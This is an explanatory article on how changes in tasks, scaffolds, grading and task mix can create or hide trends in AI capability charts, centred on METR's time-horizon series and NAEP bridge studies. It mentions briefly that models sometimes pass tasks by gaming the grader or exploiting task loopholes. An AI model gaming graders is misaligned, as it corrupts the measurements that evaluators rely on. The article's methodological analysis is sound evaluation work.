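# How Changes in Measurement Create or Hide Trends in AI Capability

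## How AI capability is charted over time

A capability time series is a set of scores for AI models plotted against the models' release dates. Researchers use these charts to see how fast AI is improving, and forecasters extend the trend line to estimate when models will reach a given level. The charts also matter for safety policy, because many developers of frontier models (models among the most capable at their release) have committed to choosing precautions based on what the models can do. Each score depends on a testing procedure with many settings, and few procedures stay the same for long. If the settings change over the years, the line can steepen or flatten without a matching change in the models.

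### The parts of a series

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For the first version, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on a fixed set of 170 tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions that a programmer answers in seconds, such as which of four files is likely to contain a password. A programmer needs about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rule from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code.

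A language model only produces text, so for all but the shortest tasks the evaluator runs it in a scaffold (or harness), software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions in a loop. Most models in the study got a plain scaffold with access to Python and a command line. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview seemed to struggle with tools, so Kwa and colleagues gave them different scaffolds. In the scaffold for o1, the model proposes six actions at each step and scores them, and the software carries out the one with the highest score.

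Elicitation effort is what an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance: tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), attempts, settings and tuning. Kwa and colleagues applied this effort unevenly, putting two to three weeks of engineering into each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet but making at most minor changes for the other models. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

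The grading rule turns a model's output into a pass, a fail or a score, and in this suite a program applies it. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold at roughly human performance and counted anything below it as a failure, so partial progress on the hardest tasks mostly earned no credit.

Evaluators also have to choose which models to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its estimates, warns that it is not a complete record of the most capable models. One evaluation typically takes at least a week or two, including human review of passes that a model may have obtained by gaming the grader, and METR's staff cannot evaluate every release.

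Analysts draw the trend line last, usually on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis, and its slope can be given as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

### What the vertical axis can show

The simplest way to chart AI capability over time is to plot percentage scores on one benchmark, a standard test that many developers run. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. The older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's later models did far better, with 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o a year later and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 the year after that.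 About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to be useful in distinguishing between them.

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test than MMLU from early 2025, rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026, but a chart of MMLU scores alone would make AI progress appear to have nearly stopped after 2023. Even well short of saturation, percentages are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. Going from 40% to 50% does not necessarily take as much improvement as going from 80% to 90%, and scores on different benchmarks are not in the same unit.

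A stitched index puts many benchmarks on a common scale by linking them through the models they share. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers any model with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between models and changes in slope are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. The index is fitted to all the data at once, so a new result can slightly shift the scores of old models that nobody has retested.

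Some charts track training compute instead of test scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it is an input to capability rather than a direct measure of it. According to figures cited by Kwa and colleagues, it grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the leading models of early 2025. A training-compute series cannot saturate, but it doesn't show the capability that developers gain by using better algorithms with the same compute.

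METR charts AI capability in human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the human time at which a fitted curve gives the model a stated probability of success, usually 50%. The term can be misread as how long a model can run unattended, which it does not measure. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

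### Calculating a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times are spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. They estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

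Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 study and six in METR's current practice, and the grading rule marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model separately, the analyst fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a group of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that such groups don't dominate the fit.

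The curve is based on item response models, which estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results. METR's version instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, and so assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption.

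Take an invented model and three tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Human time of the task | Successes | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 60 minutes | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 2 of 8 | 25% |

With natural logarithms, a curve with h = 60 minutes and β ≈ 0.79 passes through all three success rates. For the shortest task, 0.79 × (log 60 − log 15) is about 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 0.75. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success probability. The 80% horizon is about 10 minutes of human time, where the argument of σ is 1.39. Real data don't fit this neatly, so the software finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

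The final step is to regress log h on release date. Suppose another invented model, released 14 months earlier, had a horizon of 15 minutes. The horizon doubled twice, from 15 to 60 minutes, so the doubling time is seven months. With more than two models, the points scatter around a line whose slope is estimated by least squares, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by that slope.

An AI agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours may succeed much more or less than half the time on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded in every run on around a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

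### The 2025 result and what came after

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, the first model in the series, to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only around 15 minutes, but 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

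Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain hard ones lowers every model's estimate but leaves the slope much the same. The slope also matters more for forecasting. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but another 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

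The newest models in the study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the long-run line, though by a margin that was hard to tell from noise. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger task suite, estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information and writes that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 3.6-month figure needs some caution, because Faisal also gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, while Kwa and colleagues reported seven.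 The shorter doubling times describe later years, so they don't in themselves contradict the original one. The estimate in *Time Horizon 1.1* for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

### Why no single test spans the whole period

A test can measure a model's capability only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. Kwa and colleagues first ran into the lower limit, where tasks are too hard for the models. They began with two existing collections of tasks. The shortest tasks took people about a minute, and models from before 2023 failed everything longer than that. This left nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose time horizons doubled about every six months, with very wide error bars. For the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was three months. To measure older models, the researchers wrote 66 new tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, which allowed them to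 include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-2 still could not attempt the longer tasks, because it takes in too little text at once to work in the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues entered zeros for it on those tasks, which was reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on them.

By early 2026, the upper limit of METR's task suite had become the problem. Its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved some of them. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Saturation pushes scores together near the maximum on a percentage benchmark, but in a time-horizon series it leaves the interval with almost no upper bound, because the model fails too few tasks to show where its ability ends. Joel Becker of METR told Lee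 that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20. METR has since labelled measurements above 16 hours with that suite as unreliable.

Only harder tasks can fix this, so METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls for building them as capabilities advance. But they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can set aside several weeks for it. Researchers also can't simply prepare the tests far in advance. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027, let alone 2035, because no benchmark at the time was hard enough to challenge them.

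Researchers can run only some old models on a new test, because developers withdraw others. OpenAI had retired the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time of the 2025 study, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available substitutes but kept the original models' release dates. A series from GPT-2 to the present therefore has to combine results from different tests. When METR enlarged its test suite in January 2026, it made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it kept the old estimates in the new trend line.

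## What makes a trend spurious

A spurious trend is the part of a plotted slope or bend that comes from measurement drift. Drift is a change over time in how evaluators measure models that shifts scores without any change in the models. A slope can come partly from drift and still reflect a great deal of real progress, so analysts need to estimate how large the spurious part is.

### Capability plus measurement

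Let y(t) be the logarithm of the score plotted for a model released at date t. It has two components:

y(t) = c(t) + m(t)

The capability term, c(t), is the log score the model would get under fixed conditions, meaning the same tasks, scaffold, elicitation effort and grading rule for every model in the series. The measurement term, m(t), is how much the evaluator's actual conditions raise or lower that score. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling. If a model has a time horizon of 30 minutes under the fixed conditions, and an evaluator with a laxer grading rule measures 60 minutes, m is 1.

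The slope of y is the slope of c plus the slope of m, so a constant error does not affect the slope of y. A suite of unusually hard tasks can therefore lower every model's horizon without changing the doubling time. The slope of y differs from the slope of c only when m changes with release date.

### Shifted levels, changed slopes and false bends

Suppose capability doubles every seven months. Over two years, c rises by 24/7, or about 3.43 doublings. Suppose also that evaluators allow more tokens and attempts each month, and that by the end of the two years this extra effort has doubled the measured horizon. Then y rises by 4.43 doublings, and the chart shows a doubling time of 24/4.43, or about 5.4 months. If there was no drift in the years before, the line bends upward where the drift begins, and AI progress appears to speed up even though capability grew at a constant rate.

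The effect of the same factor of 2 depends on when it enters the series. In the table, capability doubles every seven months for six years.

| Measurement drift | Doubling time on the chart |
|---|---|
| None, or a constant error | 7 months |
| Gradual gain of a factor of 2 over the last two years | 7 months, then 5.4 |
| Gradual gain of a factor of 2 over all six years | 6.4 months |
| Sudden gain of a factor of 2 halfway through | 7 months on each side of the jump, but 6.1 for one line through all the points |
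| Gradual loss of a factor of 2 over the last two years | 7 months, then 9.9 |

A sudden gain from a change in measurement conditions raises the trend line without changing its slope. An analyst who knows when the change happened can fit a separate line to the data on each side. A single least-squares line fitted to all the data turns the jump into extra slope. If releases are evenly spaced and the jump comes halfway through, the error is larger than from gradual drift of the same total size, because the full gain applies to every model in the second half and to none in the first.

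Drift can also hide a real change. If capability growth had sped up to one doubling every 5.4 months in the last two years, the gradual loss in the table's last row would have cancelled the acceleration, and the chart would have shown a straight line with a seven-month doubling time.

### A change in the mix of tasks

The average score on a test can change even if the individual tasks and grading rules stay the same. A model that solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones scores 50% on a suite with equal numbers of each. If the evaluator cuts the share of hard tasks to 25%, the same model scores 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in the weights of its parts.

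A change in the mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose that a newer model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, clearly more of each than the older model. On the original half-and-half suite it would score 62.5%. But if the evaluator has since raised the share of hard tasks to 75%, it scores just under 49% and appears slightly worse than the older model. Applying the same weights to both models' results shows the gain, provided that the tasks labelled "hard" are equally hard in both suites.

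Something similar happened in New York State when it introduced exams based on the Common Core, a set of school standards that many US states adopted. Many people read the first results as a dramatic decline in student achievement, but Cronin and Jensen (2014), in *The phantom collapse of student achievement in New York*, concluded that achievement may have risen.

### Distortions that are not drift

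Random noise scatters points on both sides of a trend line, and its effect on the estimated slope shrinks as evaluators add models and repeat runs. The error from measurement drift doesn't shrink this way, so more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. A confidence interval based on the scatter does not account for this error.

Test conditions can change over time in a way that adds noise but not bias. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed results from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Almost all models released before September 2024 had made ten attempts at each problem, while most later ones had made only one. A success rate from one attempt is noisier than a rate from ten, but it is the same on average. When Meng and colleagues planted a known effect in simulated data with the real attempt counts, their method recovered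 it. If the benchmark had instead counted a problem as solved whenever any attempt succeeded, going from ten attempts to one would have lowered the later scores.

Training on test questions inflates a score by changing the model, while the measuring procedure stays the same. If this contamination grows over the years, it can steepen a trend just as drift does. Evaluators need different checks to find it, because running the model on the same questions under old and new conditions won't reveal that it was trained on them.

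Something similar happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US survey of what schoolchildren know. A question about acid rain was in its science tests in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* reports that the question became easier, presumably because the news media covered acid rain more and not because students had become better at science. An item has measurement invariance when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of success on it, whatever group or year they come from. The acid rain question had lost this property, which can happen even when a test isn't changed.

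Meng and colleagues tested LiveCodeBench for invariance between older and newer AI models. They estimated each model's ability from easy and medium problems, then checked whether it predicted success on hard ones. Models released after September 2024 did better than predicted. Under the most conservative assumption, the difference was 0.40 in log odds, enough to raise a success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%. Better agent software cannot explain the gain, since LiveCodeBench uses no scaffold. The gain seems to be real, but it makes the amount of progress on a chart depend partly on how many hard problems the test contains.

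Meng and colleagues found that gains in METR's data appeared to shift toward longer tasks mostly because of a ceiling effect. Models that already pass nearly all the short tasks can improve only on the longer ones, so a single rising ability reproduces most of the pattern.

A test can also measure the wrong skill. Scores on a multiple-choice exam may not reliably predict whether a model can do office work. But if the testing procedure stays fixed, the trend in scores correctly describes progress at answering exam questions, and the mistake is treating it as progress at a different skill.

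Finally, a scale's units can be unequal. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) sets out the standard distinction between an ordinal scale, which only ranks results, and an interval scale, whose steps are equal. Any transformation that preserves the order is legitimate on an ordinal scale, so an analyst can create or remove a bend in a trend by relabelling the axis, even without any drift.

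### The reading anomaly of 1986

NAEP, which began in 1969, tests new samples of children each round, so a trend compares, for example, one year's nine-year-olds with another's. Between the 1984 and 1986 reading tests, the estimated performance of 17-year-olds fell too sharply to be credible (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Nine-year-olds also did worse, though by less, and 13-year-olds did slightly better. This was apparently the first such abnormal result in the survey's 18 years, and it delayed publication by months (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*).

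The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the survey, had recently redesigned it. Between 1984 and 1986, questions moved to different places in the test booklets and appeared next to different questions. A question can be harder near the end of a booklet, when students are tired or short of time. But the item response model ETS used to put the two years on one scale gave a question the same difficulty wherever it appeared, so an effect of placement could look like a change in the students.

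ETS first checked for errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled these out, but it could not rule out that one or more of the changes to the test had caused the decline. ETS also could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. In terms of the equation, it had y for each year but could not tell how much of the change in y came from c and how much from m.

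The US Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most of the panel also blamed the test. Students took it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and answered more background questions. The gap between low and high scorers was also much wider than in 1984, and the panel suggested that the changes had hurt weaker students most. If so, m differed from student to student, and adding a constant to every score would not have corrected it.

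The panel also thought that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have caused more students to drop out for a time, which would have removed some weaker 17-year-olds from the sample. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. She attributed it partly to a move away from phonics, which teaches children to read by linking letters to sounds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

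To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students in 1988. Two random samples from the same population have the same ability on average, so c is the same for both and, apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from the tests. This bridge study provided the estimate of m that the earlier data could not.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the analysis in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, often cited as Beaton and Zwick. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), they concluded that reading ability declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the fall on the original chart was therefore spurious. That chart showed 13-year-olds improving slightly, so the changes to the test had apparently hidden a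 small decline at that age.

The study left some doubt because it measured the effect of the changes on students in 1988, and the correction assumes that the effect was the same in 1986. The most likely cause was the new context of the old questions, but Zwick and colleagues described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 scores out of its trend. Chall was right that there had been some decline, though far less than the original scores implied. The report recommended keeping the measure the same when measuring change.

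NAEP couldn't keep its tests the same and also keep them up to date. According to Kolen, it therefore separated the long-term trend assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures, from a main assessment that could change.

### Bridge runs for AI models

In AI evaluation, a bridge run tests the same models under both the old and the new conditions. Moses calls this a single-group design; NAEP instead used randomly equivalent groups. The single-group design suits AI models better than students, because a model with fixed weights starts the second test unchanged, while a student may learn or tire during the first. An evaluator can also still run a 2024 model if its developer hasn't withdrawn it, whereas the nine-year-olds of 1984 were 13 by 1988 and could no longer take the new test as nine-year-olds.

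Suppose that an evaluator adopts a better scaffold and measures three models with both versions. The horizons below are invented.

| Model | Old scaffold | New scaffold, first case | New scaffold, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Middle | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Newest | 80 minutes | 120 minutes | 180 minutes |

In the first case, the new scaffold multiplies every horizon by 1.5, so the evaluator can multiply the old results by the same factor and continue the series. In the second case, the average factor (the geometric mean) is also 1.5, but the oldest model gains nothing and the newest gains a factor of 2.25. From the oldest model to the newest, the horizon doubles twice with the old scaffold and almost 3.2 times with the new one. No single correction can join the two series, and an evaluator who did a bridge run on the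 middle model alone would not have seen the problem.

Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, ranks bridge studies for NAEP by how well they protect against spurious trends. A bronze study puts a few old questions into the new test. A silver study gives both complete versions at the later date. A gold study gives both versions at both dates, which shows whether the effect of changing the test varies over time. AI evaluators can do the equivalent of a gold study after the fact by running old and new models under both sets of conditions. METR's re-estimates of earlier models on its enlarged task suite served as a bridge, but the series has no bridge for its oldest models.

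Bridge studies often find little drift. In 2004, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs NAEP, updated the survey's long-term trend assessment. Among other changes, it removed "I don't know" as an answer option and stopped using audio tapes to pace students through the questions. About 14,000 students per subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new mathematics test, according to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*. The results differed by only a few points, Haertel reports, and NCES continued both trend lines. NCES also kept NAEP's main reading and mathematics trends when it moved from paper to digital tests, and it attributes this partly to the use of randomly equivalent samples.

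A bridge between two tests can fail if they measure different abilities. *Coming to Terms*, a chapter on linking educational tests, notes that when one group takes both tests, the correlation between the scores gives some evidence of whether the tests have equivalent content. It also warns that a link between two tests may not hold across populations. A correction estimated on 2023 chatbots may therefore be wrong for 2026 agents.

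### Whether tools count as capability

Newer models can use tools that older ones cannot, such as a command line or a web browser. If an evaluator starts providing these tools, scores rise, and the definition of drift alone doesn't determine whether the rise belongs in c or m.

Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes with or without tools, because it cannot operate them. A model released 14 months later has a horizon of 60 minutes without tools and 120 minutes with them. A researcher measuring improvement in unaided work should withhold tools from both models, which shows one doubling in 14 months. Giving tools only to the newer model would show an increase from 30 to 120 minutes, adding a spurious second doubling.

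Another researcher may want to know what models can do on a computer. Both models should then get tools, and the horizon doubles twice, which is once every seven months. The older model's failure to use the tools is a lack of the capability being measured, and withholding them from the newer model would hide half of the progress.

A third researcher may ask what people could accomplish with AI at each date. That series should use the best software available at the time, so the scaffold has to change. Running a 2023 model in a 2026 scaffold would give it an advantage that its users did not have in 2023. Better software is part of the progress here, although it would be drift in a series about models alone. Meng and colleagues point out that newer models usually run with newer scaffolds, so ordinary agent benchmarks cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

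School mathematics has changed in the same way. Haertel notes that the objectives for 17-year-olds in NAEP's first mathematics test included calculating with a slide rule. By 1992, older students could use scientific calculators in the main assessment. The revised tests of the early 1990s were different enough that NAEP began new trend lines for them, while the long-term series kept its objectives from 1981–82, so the two series used different definitions of mathematical skill. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) warns that a new definition can show more progress, while an old one can miss progress that has occurred.

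Ho suggests updating the definition gradually and compares the result to a consumer price index, in which mobile phones replace rotary phones as people's purchases change. Such an index can track progress over any period of four to eight years, but the same score may represent different skills at the beginning and end of a much longer series.

Meng and colleagues specify that they measure deployed models as people use them, including any reasoning the models do before answering. The extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning therefore count as part of their capability. In a study of what models can do with a fixed number of tokens, the increase in tokens would be measurement drift.

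## When the mix of tasks changes

In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite behind its time-horizon chart, and the trend became steeper. The horizon of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the original suite, Time Horizon 1, and every 131 days on the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR ran several of the same models on both suites, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the new tasks from the progress of the models.

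### From 170 tasks to 228

Of the original 170 tasks, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. Another 66 were the very short tasks that METR wrote for the oldest models. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take people at least eight hours.

METR added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the first version but had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and changed 53 by rewriting the task, revising its human completion time, or both. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The other 102 original tasks stayed the same and make up less than half of the new suite.

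The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty in the estimates for the strongest models. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the human times for the long tasks became less certain. METR had timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but on only five of the 31 in the new one, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

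Adding long tasks to an ordinary benchmark lowers every model's score, but adding them to a suite that measures time horizons doesn't necessarily change a model's horizon. If a model passes a quarter of the suite's original four-hour tasks and a quarter of the new ones, the logistic curve fitted to its results stays where it was. The horizon moves when the new tasks are harder or easier for AI than old tasks of the same length, or when success rates don't follow a logistic curve.

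### Older models fell and newer ones rose

Besides the models that developers had withdrawn, METR left out those that needed a different scaffold or had been too far from the frontier at release to affect the trend, and re-estimated 14 in all. These are the horizons of seven models on both suites, in minutes:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
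| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two oldest models lost a third or more of their horizons and all the newer ones gained, so the slope rose. A constant error would have moved every model by the same percentage. The table also shows that small differences between models can depend on the choice of tasks. The November version of GPT-4 looked 57% better than the March version on the old tasks, but the two are practically equal on the new ones.

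GPT-5 came out 877 days after the March version of GPT-4. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon is 25.6 times GPT-4's (138/5.4). That is 4.676 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 25.6), or one every 188 days. On the new suite, it is 61.1 times GPT-4's (214/3.5), which is 5.934 doublings, or one every 148 days. The models and their release dates are the same in both calculations. About half of the extra 1.26 doublings comes from GPT-4's lower result on the new suite and half from GPT-5's higher one.

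METR also moved to a different evaluation platform at this time, but it attributes only a small share of the changes to that. It had tested the March GPT-4 with the new tasks on the old platform, so the platform can't explain why that model's result fell. METR also ran three models on both suites using the old platform. Moving from the old tasks to the new ones, GPT-4o went from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 56, and o3 went from 94 to 116. The increase from GPT-4o to o3 was therefore 3.4 doublings on the old tasks and 4.3 on the new ones. This is the clearest evidence that changing the tasks steepened the trend, though it covers only three models and the results vary somewhat from run to run.

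METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is natural when a suite grows without a rigid rule for choosing tasks. The old models' losses and the new models' gains are consistent with the suite's shorter tasks becoming harder for AI, relative to the time they take humans, and its longer tasks becoming easier.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many of theirs. Overlapping suites should agree more closely than independent ones, so this result is less reassuring than it would be if the tasks were all new. METR describes the new trend as 20% more rapid, which is roughly the fall in the doubling time. Measured in doublings per year, growth is 26% faster, at 2.8 instead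 of 2.2.

Neither figure is spurious, because each describes progress on one set of tasks. Measurement drift would have affected the trend if METR had kept the old results for old models and used the new tasks only for new ones. Combining GPT-4's 5.4 minutes with GPT-5's 214 minutes would give a doubling time of 165 days, which is wrong for both suites and matches the old trend since 2023 only by coincidence. It would be a similar mistake to read 165 days as last year's speed and 131 days as this year's, since both figures cover models since 2023.

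*METR time horizons now 10x year* took the update as confirmation that progress had sped up from about threefold to about tenfold a year, but warned that METR's choice of tasks could be responsible. For models released since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new suite shortened this to 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. The new tasks therefore made the recent trend steeper, but it was already much steeper than the long-run trend on the old tasks.

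### Why the long-run figure stayed at 196 days

Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both suites. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the new trend line reuses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Those three points are far from the others in both date and horizon, so they strongly affect the slope. The horizon doubles 13.1 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5 with the old estimate for Opus 4.5, and 13.2 times with the new one. An 11% gain at the top of the chart hardly matters over that many doublings, but the same kind of change matters a good deal over the five or six doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

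The points for the GPT-4 models, in the middle of the period, did fall. With the early points fixed and the latest ones slightly higher, the chart now bends a little more. METR reports that a straight line fits the points slightly less well than before, although its slope is the same.

Carrying over the old estimate was probably harmless for GPT-2, because its horizon depends almost entirely on tasks that take a person a few seconds, and METR added no tasks of that kind. The effect is harder to judge for GPT-3.5, because METR did not run it on the new suite. If its horizon had fallen on the new tasks as GPT-4's did, the whole early part of the chart would look different. Some of the new bend between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may therefore come from joining results from two suites.

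### Few tasks near the frontier

Even when the task suite is fixed, different tasks mostly determine the estimated horizons of different models, because only tasks near a model's limit have much influence on its estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks hardly affected its estimate.

In 2025, the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to almost five. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so much of that year's trend depended on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its fitted horizon was slightly under an hour because it failed every task between two and four hours. Most of the six tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden code. Developers were wary of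 training models to hack, so these failures may reflect that caution more than a general difficulty with three-hour work.

Uneven task difficulty can change the slope of a trend even when the suite stays the same. If the few tasks that take humans one to two hours happen to be easy for AI, horizons rise quickly through that range. If the next few are hard, progress seems to stall. Nguyen and Fithian found such a stretch between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time.

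METR acknowledges that it has too few long tasks. It says the wide intervals come largely from uncertainty about the task suite, which all models share, so the ranking of two models is usually more certain than either model's horizon. This argument works well for rankings but less well for the slope of the trend, because a group of unusually easy or hard tasks affects only the models whose horizons are close to those tasks' lengths, as the different changes for GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest.

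By February 2026, METR described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. The obvious remedy is to add more long tasks. METR and Epoch AI also built MirrorCode, a set of large programming tasks in which a model has to recreate existing software. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. But the MirrorCode tasks turned out to be less like the rest of METR's suite, and models had partly saturated them before development was finished. Adding many of them would have extended the chart's range but also changed the kind of work it covers.

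### Skills that developers train for

The subjects of the tasks in HCAST are public. Most tasks in the range of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has openly trained its Codex coding models for both. A developer has commercial reasons to do this, whether or not it is thinking of METR's chart. A company that wanted a higher time horizon could also buy or generate similar practice problems, and with so few tasks in the range, one or two more successes would be enough to change the result.

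If developers train models more for tasks like those in METR's suite, the models would really be better at them, so the slope of the trend would be correct for the suite. But it would be too steep as an estimate of progress at work that developers train for less. This matters because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best when a program can check the answer, and METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can check.

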